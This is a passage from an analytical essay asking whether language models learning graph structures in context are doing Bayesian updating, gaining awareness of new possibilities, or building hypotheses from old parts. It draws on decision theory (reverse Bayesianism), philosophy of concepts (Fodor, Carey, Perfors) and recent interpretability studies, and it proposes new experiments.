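p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁ … zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁ … zₙ).

The prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for a later one when the model generates the observations in between. Those generated observations add no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the model's predictions.

The table learner satisfies this exactly. After apple, it gives bird a probability of 6.1/11.6, or 0.526. Suppose it now generates one more successor of apple. If the successor is bird, the probability of bird rises to 7.1/12.6, and otherwise it falls to 6.1/12.6. The average is

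0.526 × 0.563 + 0.474 × 0.484 = 0.526.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Violations became more frequent when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

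They acknowledge that long generated sequences are a harsh test. A model with a 1 per cent chance of losing the pattern at each step has a 63 per cent chance of losing it at least once in 100 steps. The data were also simple and artificial. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried a more ordinary setting, in which Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift largely disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers sampled from the model. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

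Passing the test wouldn't prove exchangeability either. A copier could update its probability for "bird" by keeping 80 per cent of the old value and adding 0.2 whenever "bird" occurs. It would pass because its prediction stays the same on average when the next word is sampled from that prediction. But it gives recent observations more weight than old ones, so its predictions depend on their order.

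### Comparing beliefs with the exact answer

Other recent tests give the model a problem with a known Bayesian solution. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a model recommends one of three flights, learns which one the user preferred, and repeats this for five rounds. An ideal assistant would infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. Gemma-2 9B made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant barely more often than chance. After fine-tuning on the ideal assistant's recommendations, agreement rose to 84 per cent, compared with 69 per cent after fine-tuning on the users' true choices.

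In the model trained on the assistant, linear probes recovered approximate prior and posterior beliefs, most clearly from layers 15 to 25. Changing these representations partly changed the recommendations. A Bayesian reading of graph tracing would gain similar support if probes could find a model's probabilities for different layouts and interventions could change them. But here the model acquired its beliefs about preferences through further training. The prompt alone was not enough, even though four preferences with five possible values each allow at most 625 combinations.

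In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to state their probabilities as evidence came in, for example about which of several invented classes a protein belonged to. Without written reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posterior when a formula was available and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no simple formula. A model that writes out a calculation can apply Bayes' rule to hypotheses listed in the prompt, so we can't infer from this success whether its ordinary next-token predictions average over latents.

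These results need not conflict with the close fit that Bigelow and colleagues found, because the two studies used different standards. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the prior and the rate of learning from the model's own behaviour, so a model could fit well with any prior, even if it learned too slowly. Filbry and colleagues fixed the prior and compared the model's beliefs with the one correct posterior, so a model whose beliefs moved smoothly in the direction of the evidence, but by the wrong amount, would not match.

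### A version of the test for walks

The words in a walk are not exchangeable, since swapping two of them usually creates impossible steps. A prior over transition tables instead gives the same probability to any two walks with the same first word and the same number of each kind of step. On the four-word ring, "apple bird apple math apple" and "apple math apple bird apple" meet this condition. The table learner makes the same predictions after both, while a copier that favours recent pairs would lean towards math after the first and bird after the second. In a long prompt, researchers could swap whole loops that begin and end at apple and check whether the predictions change.

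In their review of earlier work, Filbry and colleagues cite evidence that language models weight examples by their position in the context. Such weighting would count against the idea that the latent variable is a fixed transition table, but a defender of the Bayesian account could propose tables that change slowly over time. That would be a reasonable prior for a model trained on ordinary text, where the topic often shifts and recent text is a better guide than older text to what comes next.

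## Becoming aware of a new possibility

Bayesian updating moves probability among possibilities that a learner already has. Suppose a learner reading a walk over sixteen words has considered only two layouts, a ring and a line, and divides all its probability between them. Conditioning on the walk will never give a grid any probability. But people do think of possibilities they had never considered, and economists and philosophers have studied how their beliefs should change when this happens. Their work helps state more exactly what it would mean for a language model to gain a new idea as it reads.

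### When the list of possibilities changes

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe an agent that can consider a set of basic propositions and anything it can build from them using "and", "or" and "not". The agent assigns a probability to each of these propositions. Its awareness grows when the set gains new basic propositions.

To condition on a proposition A, the agent replaces its probability for any other proposition B with

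P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A).

Both propositions must already be in the set. If the grid isn't in the set, the agent can't update the grid's probability because it hasn't assigned one. Adding the grid with a probability of zero doesn't help, since conditioning never raises a probability from zero.

Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a trip to the cinema. You don't know which film is showing, but you expect it to be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If you then realize that the language may be easy or difficult, each of the four possibilities splits in two. This is refinement. If you realize instead that the film could be a drama, you add French drama and German drama to your list. This is expansion, because the genres you had in mind didn't cover every case.

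For a learner that has considered only a ring and a line, becoming aware of the grid is an expansion. Realizing that the ring might allow steps in only one direction would be a refinement.

### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for such changes comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratio between the probabilities of any two old ones should stay the same:

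P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P is the agent's probability before the change and P⁺ its probability afterwards.

Suppose the learner gives the ring a probability of 0.6 and the line 0.4. It then thinks of the grid and gives it 0.25. It must divide the remaining 0.75 between the ring and the line in their old ratio of three to two, so their probabilities fall to 0.45 and 0.30. If the learner instead splits the ring into a one-way and a two-way version, the two versions must add up to 0.6, and the line stays at 0.4. The rule gets its name from reversing ordinary conditioning, which would restore the original 0.6 and 0.4 if the learner later ruled out the grid.

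In the working paper for the article, Karni and Vierø (2010) derive the ratio rule from assumptions about choice. They define a state of the world by what each available action would lead to, so two actions and two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, which is an expansion. Discovering a third action instead raises it to 2³ = 8 by splitting each old state in two, which is a refinement. Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximizes expected utility at every stage, and that a discovery changes neither the agent's attitude to risk nor its preferences between bets on the old states.

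The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that, similarly, ordinary Bayesianism does not determine which prior an agent should start with.

Karni and Vierø also distinguish being unaware of a possibility from believing it impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and about yellow fever, but assigned zero probability to a link between them. Karni and Vierø treat discovering such a link as a change in which conceivable states an agent considers possible, and they reserve "growing awareness" for the discovery of new actions and consequences. The ratio rule applies in both cases.

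### Something else

A cautious learner could keep some probability for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. It might give 0.45 to the ring, 0.30 to the line and 0.25 to the catch-all. If it then thought of the grid, it could move 0.20 from the catch-all to the grid and keep 0.05 for possibilities it still hasn't thought of. The probabilities of the ring and the line would not change. With a catch-all, every expansion is a refinement, because the new hypothesis is split off from the catch-all.

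De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that we often know a good deal about possibilities we can't describe. This is a reply to the usual objection that nobody can judge how likely "something else" is without knowing what it contains. For example, someone who has heard only of novels and poetry might receive a wrapped book from a friend who likes experimental literature. They would have good reason to expect that the book is neither, even with no idea what else it could be. De Canson adds that an agent who can consider whether the book is a novel or poetry can also consider that it is neither, so ordinary logic is enough to form the catch-all possibility.

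Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this is always coherent, because "everything else" seems to presuppose a complete list of possibilities, which the agent doesn't have. They accept that people sometimes have such thoughts, but see no reason to build them into every model of belief. Karni and Vierø (2016) modelled agents who assign some probability to discovering consequences they can't yet imagine.

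On de Canson's view, growing awareness is growing discernment. An agent comes to distinguish possibilities that it had previously lumped together, while the whole space of possibilities stays fixed. If this is right about people, a language model's awareness could grow in the same way, by the model coming to draw more distinctions among strings of tokens, even though its fixed weights determine a probability for every string before it reads anything.

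### Cases where the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who had claimed to be working late, entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair, not just a warm friendship. Then someone points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had never occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, and this change is not irrational.

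Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose that at the cinema you consider a thriller and a comedy equally likely. Once you think about how difficult the language might be, you remember that the owner has simple tastes, so you give an easy film a probability of 0.8. If you expect 70 per cent of easy films and 20 per cent of difficult ones to be thrillers, the probability of a thriller is now

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

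The ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 1 to 1.5. The numbers are only illustrative, but the reasoning is Steele and Stefánsson's.

A defender of the rule could divide the change into two steps, in which the agent first adds the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason for the second step, because nothing happens between the two for the agent to learn from. They keep the rule only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the rule much less useful, because an agent must first judge what is relevant.

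Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, makes a deeper objection with two cases. In the first, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of one half of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, you are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you assume its tails side shows a lion. Then you discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives reasonable probabilities for both cases, assuming for illustration that the new possibility gets 0.2.

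| Case | Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Singer | Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Singer | Another tenant | – | 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin | Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Coin | Tails with Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |

The starting probabilities have the same structure, but the right responses differ. The right response to the singer keeps the ratio of the landlord to Bob, while the right response to the coin keeps the ratio of heads to tails, so only the lion loses probability. Keeping every ratio wouldn't work, because "Bob" and "a tenant" started out equally likely and would have to remain so, which would give the other tenant zero probability.

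Mahtani concludes that your probabilities for the possibilities you had in mind can't determine how you should respond. Something else must, and the obvious candidate is an attitude you already had towards the possibility you hadn't thought of. You would hardly be surprised to find another tenant on your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but you would be astonished if you had often stayed in the flat and knew both men well. This difference is hard to explain if you had no attitude of any kind towards another tenant beforehand.

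Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by separating two questions. An agent first has to settle how its set of possibilities has changed, and only then can it use a rule such as reverse Bayesianism to spread probability over the new set. Schipper (2025) defends a version of the rule for agents who aren't quite certain of their prior. Such an agent has several candidate priors and acts on the one it trusts most. Each candidate follows the ratio rule, but a discovery can change which one the agent trusts most, so the agent may appear to an observer to have broken the rule.

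### The argument that the model becomes aware

The case for calling the reorganization awareness growth is short:

1. Before the walk, nothing in the model's activations places these words on this grid.
2. After the walk, something does.
3. An agent is aware only of what it represents.
4. So the model has become aware of a possibility that it was not aware of before.

The argument is appealing because it relies on something researchers can measure, rather than on the vague question of whether the model has a "new idea". But it is missing a premise. If an agent is aware only of what it represents, the model was unaware of the layout before the walk. Showing that the model is aware of the layout afterwards also requires that an agent is aware of everything it represents. Both premises are open to question.

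### Could the model already consider this layout?

Awareness growth, as decision theorists use the term, is more than gaining a new activation. Before a model reads a prompt, it has no activations, so none places apple beside bird or Paris in France. If awareness required a present activation, the model would become newly aware of Paris in every conversation that mentioned it, and the result about the grid would be quite uninteresting.

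A defender can repair the argument by including the weights, since they store facts about Paris. They almost certainly don't store the grid's random layout, because sixteen words have more possible layouts than Llama-3.1-8B has weights. The repaired premise is plausible, and it does distinguish the grid from Paris.

The remaining difficulty is that awareness may be a disposition. A person believes that giraffes are mammals even while thinking about something else. Mahtani extends this to possibilities that have never occurred to someone. On one of the readings she considers, you have a probability for such a possibility if there is a fact about how you would bet on it once the offer brought it to your attention. The closest equivalent to that offer for a language model is a description of the layout in the prompt. Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates, and the models they tested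 usually applied rules about positions much better than after reading a walk. Models can therefore make some use of an arbitrary layout as soon as someone states it, so by this standard they already had a disposition towards the layout before they read any walk.

This standard may be too generous, because it would make the model aware of all 2.6 trillion layouts of the same sixteen words. But people are in a similar position. If you have sixteen guests to seat, you could understand any seating plan someone showed you. It would be odd to say that you had all the plans in mind, and almost as odd to say that reading one let you consider a possibility you couldn't consider before. Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts, which may be different, but it's hard to see a seating plan as one.

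Steele and Stefánsson's model supports the same conclusion more precisely. If the basic propositions are statements such as "apple is next to bird", sixteen words produce 120 of them, one for each pair. In the model, every combination of truth values counts as a possibility unless the agent regards it as inconsistent. That allows up to 2¹²⁰ combinations, including every possible grid. An agent that can consider each pair separately therefore needs no new awareness to consider the whole grid, and it can discover which 24 pairs are neighbours through ordinary learning.

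This reply is weak because it assumes the agent already has every combination without having to work them out. Mahtani mentions a philosopher who considers three propositions for some time before noticing how they are related. The philosopher gains no new proposition or evidence, but something has clearly changed. A language model that first retrieves separate pairs and later has a single map of them would have changed in a similar way. Steele and Stefánsson's model can't represent this difference, so its results don't show that the difference is unimportant.

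### Does the model have the grid, and is having it enough?

It is also unclear whether anything in the model places the words on the grid after the walk. The famous picture shows averages that researchers computed, and any single vector may not lie where the picture puts its word. The vectors together certainly contain enough information to reconstruct the grid, but that doesn't show that the model is aware of it, since a sheet of paper with the walk written on it also contains enough information.

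Awareness of a new possibility requires more than information from which a grid can be reconstructed. It is reasonable to also require that some later computation in the model can use the relations among several words at once. Probes and plots of averages can't establish this, because the researcher is the one combining the words' representations. Better evidence would come from an intervention that changed only the distances between these representations and left every word identifiable.

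The decay of the structure in OLMo 2 is another problem for tying awareness so closely to geometry. If the geometry were the awareness, the model would have become aware of the 16-word line and then lost that awareness while reading more about it. People also forget possibilities, but repeated exposure is not usually the cause.

If the model does have the grid, whether that is enough for awareness depends on what the model does with it. Karni and Vierø identify an agent's beliefs from its choices, and they call a state null if the agent never cares what its actions would lead to in that state. This standard would not detect a map that never affected any answer, even if a probe could recover it clearly. The evidence that these representations are often inert therefore counts against calling the change awareness growth, while Matsutani and colleagues' evidence that practice gives them a modest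 causal role counts somewhat in favour.

Whether a model has become aware of the grid may also depend on the task. Mahtani quotes the philosopher Richard Bradley, who holds that an agent is unaware of a possibility when it isn't available to consciousness while the agent is deliberating "on some question". Leaving consciousness aside, a model might be able to use the grid to continue a walk but not to find the word two steps below apple. This claim fits the experiments better than the broader claim that the model has become aware of the grid.

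The original argument fails. If awareness means a present activation, the conclusion is true but trivial, since almost any prompt would produce awareness growth. If awareness means a disposition to take up a possibility when someone mentions it, the model was probably aware of the layout already. The claim is more plausible in de Canson's terms, as a gain in discernment. We would then need evidence that the model couldn't distinguish two layouts before the walk, and that it treats them differently afterward in ways that recalled pairs can't explain. Giving the two layouts the same probability wouldn't show that the model couldn't distinguish them, because an agent can distinguish two possibilities and still consider them equally likely.

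### Would a language model keep the old ratios?

Suppose apple has led only to bird and house so far, and plane then appears after it for the first time. Reverse Bayesianism would predict that the probabilities of bird and house as the next word fall, but the ratio between them stays the same. The graph-tracing experiments described so far did not measure this ratio. They mostly report the total probability or the average logit of all valid neighbours, which can't show whether the ratios among them changed.

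A positive result would be less interesting than it sounds. A model converts logits into probabilities in such a way that

P(bird) / P(house) = exp(ℓ_bird − ℓ_house),

where ℓ is a word's logit. If the new step raises only the logit of plane, the old ratio stays the same automatically. The table learner from the previous section also keeps it, because a step to plane changes only the denominator that bird and house share. With six steps to bird and four to house, the ratio is 6.1/4.1, or 1.49, both before and after. But this learner has given plane a positive probability from the beginning, so its awareness has not grown.

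In general, probability ratios alone can't distinguish awareness growth from selection. Conditioning a reverse Bayesian's new probabilities on the old possibilities gives exactly its old probabilities. An agent that was aware of every possibility all along, but had temporarily assumed that only the old ones could occur, would therefore have the same probabilities as the reverse Bayesian, both before and after dropping that assumption.

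They could still reveal something about the model's dispositions. The two tests below are proposals, not experiments from the literature.

The simpler one would use stories with the structure of Mahtani's two cases. The researcher would record the model's probabilities for the options in a story, then record them again in a fresh context where the story also mentions a new option. The stories would need unfamiliar details, because a model may have read about the singing tenant and the coin. If the model kept the ratio of landlord to Bob in stories of one kind and the ratio of heads to tails in stories of the other, then its probabilities for the original options couldn't determine its response. That would suggest that the model has attitudes from training towards possibilities that a prompt hasn't mentioned. Fresh contexts are an advantage over experiments on people, who can't forget a possibility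 once they have heard it.

The other test would use a prompt made of pairs of neighbours from the grid. Apple would be a corner word, with bird and house as its only neighbours. Early in the prompt, bird would follow apple six times and house four times. Several hundred pairs from the rest of the grid would come next, none containing apple, and the prompt would end with "apple". If the model relied only on recall, it would give bird about 1.5 times the probability of house. If it used the grid's structure and the fact that pairs are drawn evenly, the ratio would move to 1. A control prompt would replace the later pairs with randomly matched words, because recall might also become less sensitive to early counts as the prompt grows.

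If the ratio moved towards 1 only when the later pairs formed a grid, the new structure would affect a comparison between two old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson expect the ratio rule to fail in such cases. This result would be good evidence that the model uses the grid, though a learner with grids already in its prior would show the same shift.

### Commitments made before the discovery

The difference between learning and awareness growth matters for an agent that chooses its policy in advance. An updateless agent keeps following the policy that looked best by its original probabilities, whatever it observes later. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that an early AI system might commit itself in this way before it has thought of everything relevant. They imagine Alice playing a game of Chicken against an opponent who can predict her policy. If she is committed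 to never swerving, a normal opponent will swerve, so she loses nothing by the commitment. But some opponents may never swerve, and she loses 10 in a crash but only 1 by giving way. Giving way when the opponent dares is therefore better if the probability of such an opponent is above 1/10. If Alice considered this possibility from the start, her policy already accounts for it, and she has no reason to abandon that policy when an opponent dares. If she had never thought of it, Macé and colleagues recommend that she work out what prior she should have had and follow the policy that would have been best by that prior. This makes her exploitable, because a normal opponent can dare on purpose to make her think of the possibility. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, starts from a related problem, in which a predictor asks an agent for money every week on the basis of the same coin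 toss, and the case for paying never weakens because the agent still uses its original fifty-fifty odds. Such an agent needs to tell whether a long text has given it evidence about possibilities it had already weighed or a possibility it had missed, since only the second is a reason to reopen its commitments.

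## Building a new hypothesis from old parts

Someone who has never seen a glass bicycle can still think of one, because they know what glass is and what a bicycle is. A language model may similarly use parts it already has to build a hypothesis it did not hold before the walk, such as a grid with apple beside bird. This account is an alternative to both selection from a prior and awareness growth. Anyone who defends it must also answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a new concept.

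### Fodor's argument

Fodor gave two versions of the argument at a 2005 symposium, transcribed in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005). The first comes from his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them.
2. A learner has to state these hypotheses in concepts it already has, so it can't learn its primitive concepts in this way.
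3. Most concepts are primitive, meaning that they are not built out of simpler ones.
4. So most concepts are not learned.

Suppose a child hears some objects called "flurgs" and guesses that a thing is a flurg if it is red and round. The child can test this guess on more objects, but must already have the concepts of red and round to make it. Learning the word doesn't increase the child's expressive power, the range of thoughts the child can form, because the child could already think of something as red and round.

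This version allows for the grid, because a learner can use the words and the relation "next to" to state the complex hypothesis that apple is next to bird, bird is next to sand and so on. The disputed third premise doesn't affect this case.

Fodor's revised version removes the exception for complex concepts. It keeps the first premise and adds that anyone who can think about a property has the concept of it. To test whether "bachelor" means an unmarried man, a learner has to think about unmarried men, and so already has the concept. Fodor concludes that we can't learn a concept we don't already have. Likewise, a model that tests whether the words form a particular grid must already represent that grid.

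The weak point is the word "already". A learner who first combines "unmarried" and "man" in the morning and tests the result in the afternoon has the concept before the test, but didn't have it the day before. The argument shows only that testing a hypothesis doesn't produce the concept. It leaves open whether the learner had the concept all along and how the learner came to form the hypothesis.

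Fodor accepted that people might acquire concepts without learning them, for example by triggering, which resembles the way a young bird imprints on its mother. Cain explains in *50,000 Innate Concepts* that triggering is a "brute-causal" process. The experience causes the concept to appear but doesn't serve as evidence for a hypothesis about it.

### Placeholders and redescription

The psychologist Susan Carey argues that learning can add expressive power. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2011), she rejects the empiricist idea that all concepts are built from perceptual features, since nobody can define "cause", "seven" or "dog" in those terms. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014), she defends a process called Quinean bootstrapping, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

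Her best-known example is counting. Young children first learn "one, two, three, four, five" as an ordered list in which most of the words are placeholders with little meaning. Over many months they work out which small sets go with "one", "two" and "three". Then they notice that moving to the next word goes with adding one object, and they extend this pattern to the rest of the list. This gives "seven" a meaning that neither the list nor the child's grasp of small sets could have given it alone.

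A follower of Fodor can reply that the last step is a hypothesis like any other, and that the child must already be able to think "next word, one more object". Shea (2011) argues in *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content* that Carey avoids the paradox by rejecting a tacit assumption about how psychology explains such changes. As the title suggests, the content of a child's earlier thoughts need not explain every step towards a new concept, and some steps may be causal processes that happen to produce something useful.

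Jean Mandler, another speaker at the symposium, also rejected Fodor's first premise. She argued that babies form their first concepts by redescribing what they see in a small vocabulary of about sixteen spatial primitives, such as up, down, contact and containment. Adults can do this too. Mandler was over 50, sitting in a dull seminar and not testing any hypothesis about faces, when she noticed that people's eyes are level with their ears.

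Graph tracing resembles the first half of Carey's story. The model learns how the words relate to one another, but their positions have no further meaning, much as a child learns the order of the number words. In the second half, the model would connect those relations to something else, such as a rule about moving two steps down. Lepori and colleagues tested open-weight models on roughly this task, and the models mostly failed.

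### What a learner could represent and what it considers

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, answers Fodor while keeping hypothesis testing. She distinguishes the latent space, which contains every hypothesis a learner could represent, from the explicit space, which contains only the hypotheses the learner is now considering and can compare, test and use in inferences.

Perfors compares the latent space to everything one could type on an English typewriter with unlimited paper. That space includes *The Tempest* but no poem in Russian. The explicit space is the pages typed so far, which are the only ones a reader can use, edit or burn.

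Perfors argues that no learner can add to its latent space. If some rule explained how a new hypothesis entered the space, that rule would define a larger space that already contained the hypothesis. The only alternative is that hypotheses appear at random. She therefore calls Fodor's point "true but trivial". Every concept we have is innate in the sense that our brains could represent it, but it can still be new to the explicit space.

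For example, suppose a learner writes programs in a language with lists, numbers and comparisons, and has so far written only one, for sixteen words on a line. The program lists the words in order and counts two of them as neighbours if their positions differ by 1. To describe a four-by-four grid, the learner can still use a list but change the rule, so that two words are neighbours if their positions differ by 4, or by 1 within the same row of four. The grid program needs no new commands, so it was in the latent space from the beginning, but the learner couldn't use it to predict anything before writing it.

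A learner won't necessarily find a program just because it is in the latent space. Ten symbols can form 10²⁰ strings of length twenty, too many to try one by one. Perfors suggests that learners generate hypotheses by manipulating the primitives that define the space, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve. The step from a line to a grid is a small edit of this kind. A graph with no pattern can't be built this way, and the learner would have to list its edges. Specifying which 24 of the 120 word pairs are edges takes about 83 bits, twice the 41 bits needed to place the words on a known grid.

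In these terms, the layout of apple, bird and sand was almost certainly in Llama's latent space before the walk. The picture of the grid doesn't show whether the layout enters the explicit space, so that has to be tested. For Perfors, a hypothesis is explicit only if the learner can manipulate it, which is close to requiring that a representation be deployable. A layout that exists only in averages computed by researchers would still be latent.

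Perfors notes that neural networks also define a latent space, through their architecture and learning rules. The more useful questions are how large that space is, how strongly the learner favours some parts of it, and how well the learner searches it. The argument that fixed weights prevent anything new from entering a model concerns only the latent space, so it does not answer these questions.

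### Schemas and bindings

If a model assembles the grid from old parts, one part might be a general idea of a grid, with empty places for the words. Chaeha Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, claims that in-context learning combines two such parts. A schema is the type of task, such as naming each person's sport, and a binding is a particular pairing, such as Tim with basketball. Kim tested eight transformers and Mamba, which has a different design. The models have between 370 million and 13 billion parameters.

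Both main experiments copy activations at the last token from one prompt into another.

| | Schema test | Binding test |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Pairs names with foods | Pairs Tim with basketball |
| Second prompt | Pairs names with sports | Pairs Tim with tennis |
| What Kim copied | The output of a late MLP | The whole residual stream at layer 22 |
| What counted as success | More total probability on food words | "Basketball" as the top prediction |
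| Success rate | 100% | 62% |

Kim also measured how much of the examples' benefit remained after such a swap. In the eight transformers, MLP output from another prompt of the same type preserved 113.8 per cent of the benefit on average, slightly more than the original output. Output from a prompt of a different type preserved 0.9 per cent.

The paper calls this a double dissociation, which would require one intervention that changes the schema but leaves the binding intact, and another that does the reverse. The binding test doesn't show the reverse, because the residual stream carries both the schema and the binding, and the schema was the same in both prompts, so the test couldn't have detected a change in it. The success rates aren't comparable either, because a shift in the total probability of fifty food words is much easier to produce than one exact word.

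The 62 per cent is also hard to interpret. The model in this test, OPT-1.3B, has 24 layers, so by layer 22 the vector at the last token should nearly determine the answer. We would expect the swap to succeed almost every time the model had answered the first prompt correctly, so some of the failures may be cases where it had answered that prompt incorrectly. Kim attributes failures mainly to attention to the wrong example, but this rests on only eleven failures, in eight of which the model copied another example's answer. The paper also contradicts itself on prior knowledge, reporting 83.3 per cent success for items with strong priors in one passage and for items with weak priors in another.

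Another experiment is better evidence for schemas. Kim gave Llama-2-7B an animal's name and no examples, and the model assigned the correct sound a probability of 0.32 per cent. Adding a schema vector for the task raised this to 68.5 per cent, while a random vector of the same length raised it only to 2.4 per cent, so the schema vector evidently contains something specific to the task. But the model had already learned in training which animal makes which sound, so the vector only had to indicate that the answer should be a sound.

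### Could "grid" be a schema?

Kowalyshyn and colleagues cite Kim's paper as causal evidence that in-context learning separates into two mechanisms, schemas and bindings. That evidence may not extend to words arranged in a four-by-four grid, where the schema would be the grid and the bindings would be each word's place in it. Kim's schemas are mostly categories of answers, such as foods or sports, and a late MLP can represent one by making certain words more likely. But a grid and a ring can contain exactly the same sixteen words and differ only in how the bindings fit together, which Kim didn't test.

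*Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning* (2023) describes a sequence model that learns schemas, which are templates with slots. The model retrieves a template that suits the context and binds new tokens to its slots. If one template were a grid with sixteen slots, the model could build a new layout from it by putting apple in one slot and bird in the next. The paper's hypothesis is that transformers use similar mechanisms.

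*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2026) provides independent evidence that language models can bind arbitrary items. It studied nine models on ten binding tasks and found that the models combine three ways of retrieving the right item. A causal model with all three estimated the next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement. Binding therefore probably involves more than one mechanism, and nothing in this result requires a grid-shaped template.

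There is little evidence that Llama has a grid template. jackransome found that the plane in which the grid appears changes when the same words are rearranged. The closest thing to a schema vector for a grid is Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering vector, which had a weak effect.

A better test would take the steering vector from grids of entirely different words, so that it couldn't carry any recalled pairs of the words being tested. The researcher would add the vector to a short prompt containing a walk that crosses enough edges to show where the new words lie but misses one side of a square. If the vector made the model rate the missing side as more likely than other uncrossed pairs, and a vector from ring prompts didn't, then the model would be using "grid" as a schema.

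### If only the routine is old

On a weaker reading, the only old parts are general routines for copying and averaging, and the model never represents the grid itself. The ICLR Blogposts abstract fits this reading, since it attributes the predictions to induction circuits. The model still builds up many small facts during the prompt, such as "bird has followed apple". In Perfors's terms, these facts are explicit and the grid stays latent. The grid in the plots would then come from mixing neighbours' vectors.

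Fodor's argument does little to undermine this reading, because averaging vectors isn't testing a hypothesis. Averaging is more like Mandler's redescription than like triggering. Redescription turns what the learner has met into a simpler form without first guessing what that form will be. In triggering by imprinting, for example, a young bird can become attached to whatever it sees first, whereas the result of averaging depends in detail on which words have been neighbours.

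Hosseini and colleagues propose that a language model has a toolkit of strategies and that the context determines which one it uses. In tasks such as naming a country's capital, the path of the vectors straightened steadily only over the formatting between question and answer. They infer that continuing a sequence and answering a question rely on different mechanisms. If so, Kim's results on question-and-answer tasks may not apply to walks. The proposal also combines selection with construction, since the model could select an old procedure and use it to build new content.

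### Familiar, unfamiliar and irregular graphs

Comparing how quickly a model learns different graphs could distinguish between these interpretations. If the model only recalls pairs, it should learn a grid and an irregular graph equally fast, as long as each pair appears equally often. If it uses a grid schema, or can find the rule behind a regular graph, it should learn the grid faster.

The graph-tracing experiments by Park and colleagues, Kapl and colleagues, and Matsutani and colleagues all used regular shapes. jackransome tried several other shapes, but didn't compare learning speed on them with learning speed on a matched grid.

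*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) studies models that learn irregular graphs in training, not from a prompt. The models train on walks on Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which edges are placed between nodes at random. One of these graphs has 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, so each node has about 13 neighbours on average.

A fair comparison within a prompt could use three graphs of sixteen words. The first is a four-by-four grid whose opposite sides are joined. The second places the words in a circle and connects those that are one or five places apart, which is a simple rule but an unfamiliar shape. The third has randomly drawn edges. Every word would have four neighbours on each graph, for a total of 32 edges per graph. The first two graphs each split into two groups of eight words with edges only between the groups, so the third should too.

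The prompts should list randomly drawn pairs of neighbours, as Park and colleagues did for their ring, because a walk may take longer to get around some graphs than others. After 64 pairs, about four of the 32 edges would not have appeared in either order. The most informative measure would compare the probability the model gives to neighbours joined by these unseen edges with the probability it gives to words that are not neighbours.

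| What the model does | Joined-up grid | Unfamiliar regular graph | Irregular graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in a stored grid | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| Builds a rule from simpler parts | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Recalls pairs and averages vectors | Same speed | Same speed | Same speed |

Equal speed on all three graphs would strongly favour the weaker reading. Faster learning on the regular graphs would be harder to interpret, because an induction head that matches similar words might predict a missing edge from shared neighbours without using any rule. To reduce this problem, the researcher could choose an irregular graph in which about as many pairs of words share neighbours as in the regular ones.

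Plots of the vectors would be a poor way to compare the graphs, because some graphs don't fit neatly into a few dimensions. On the joined-up grid, the energy share is 0.267 when all the words are equally far apart, and at least 0.125 in any layout. On the ordinary grid, it can fall below 0.04. A model could therefore have learned every edge of the joined-up grid and still produce a less impressive plot.
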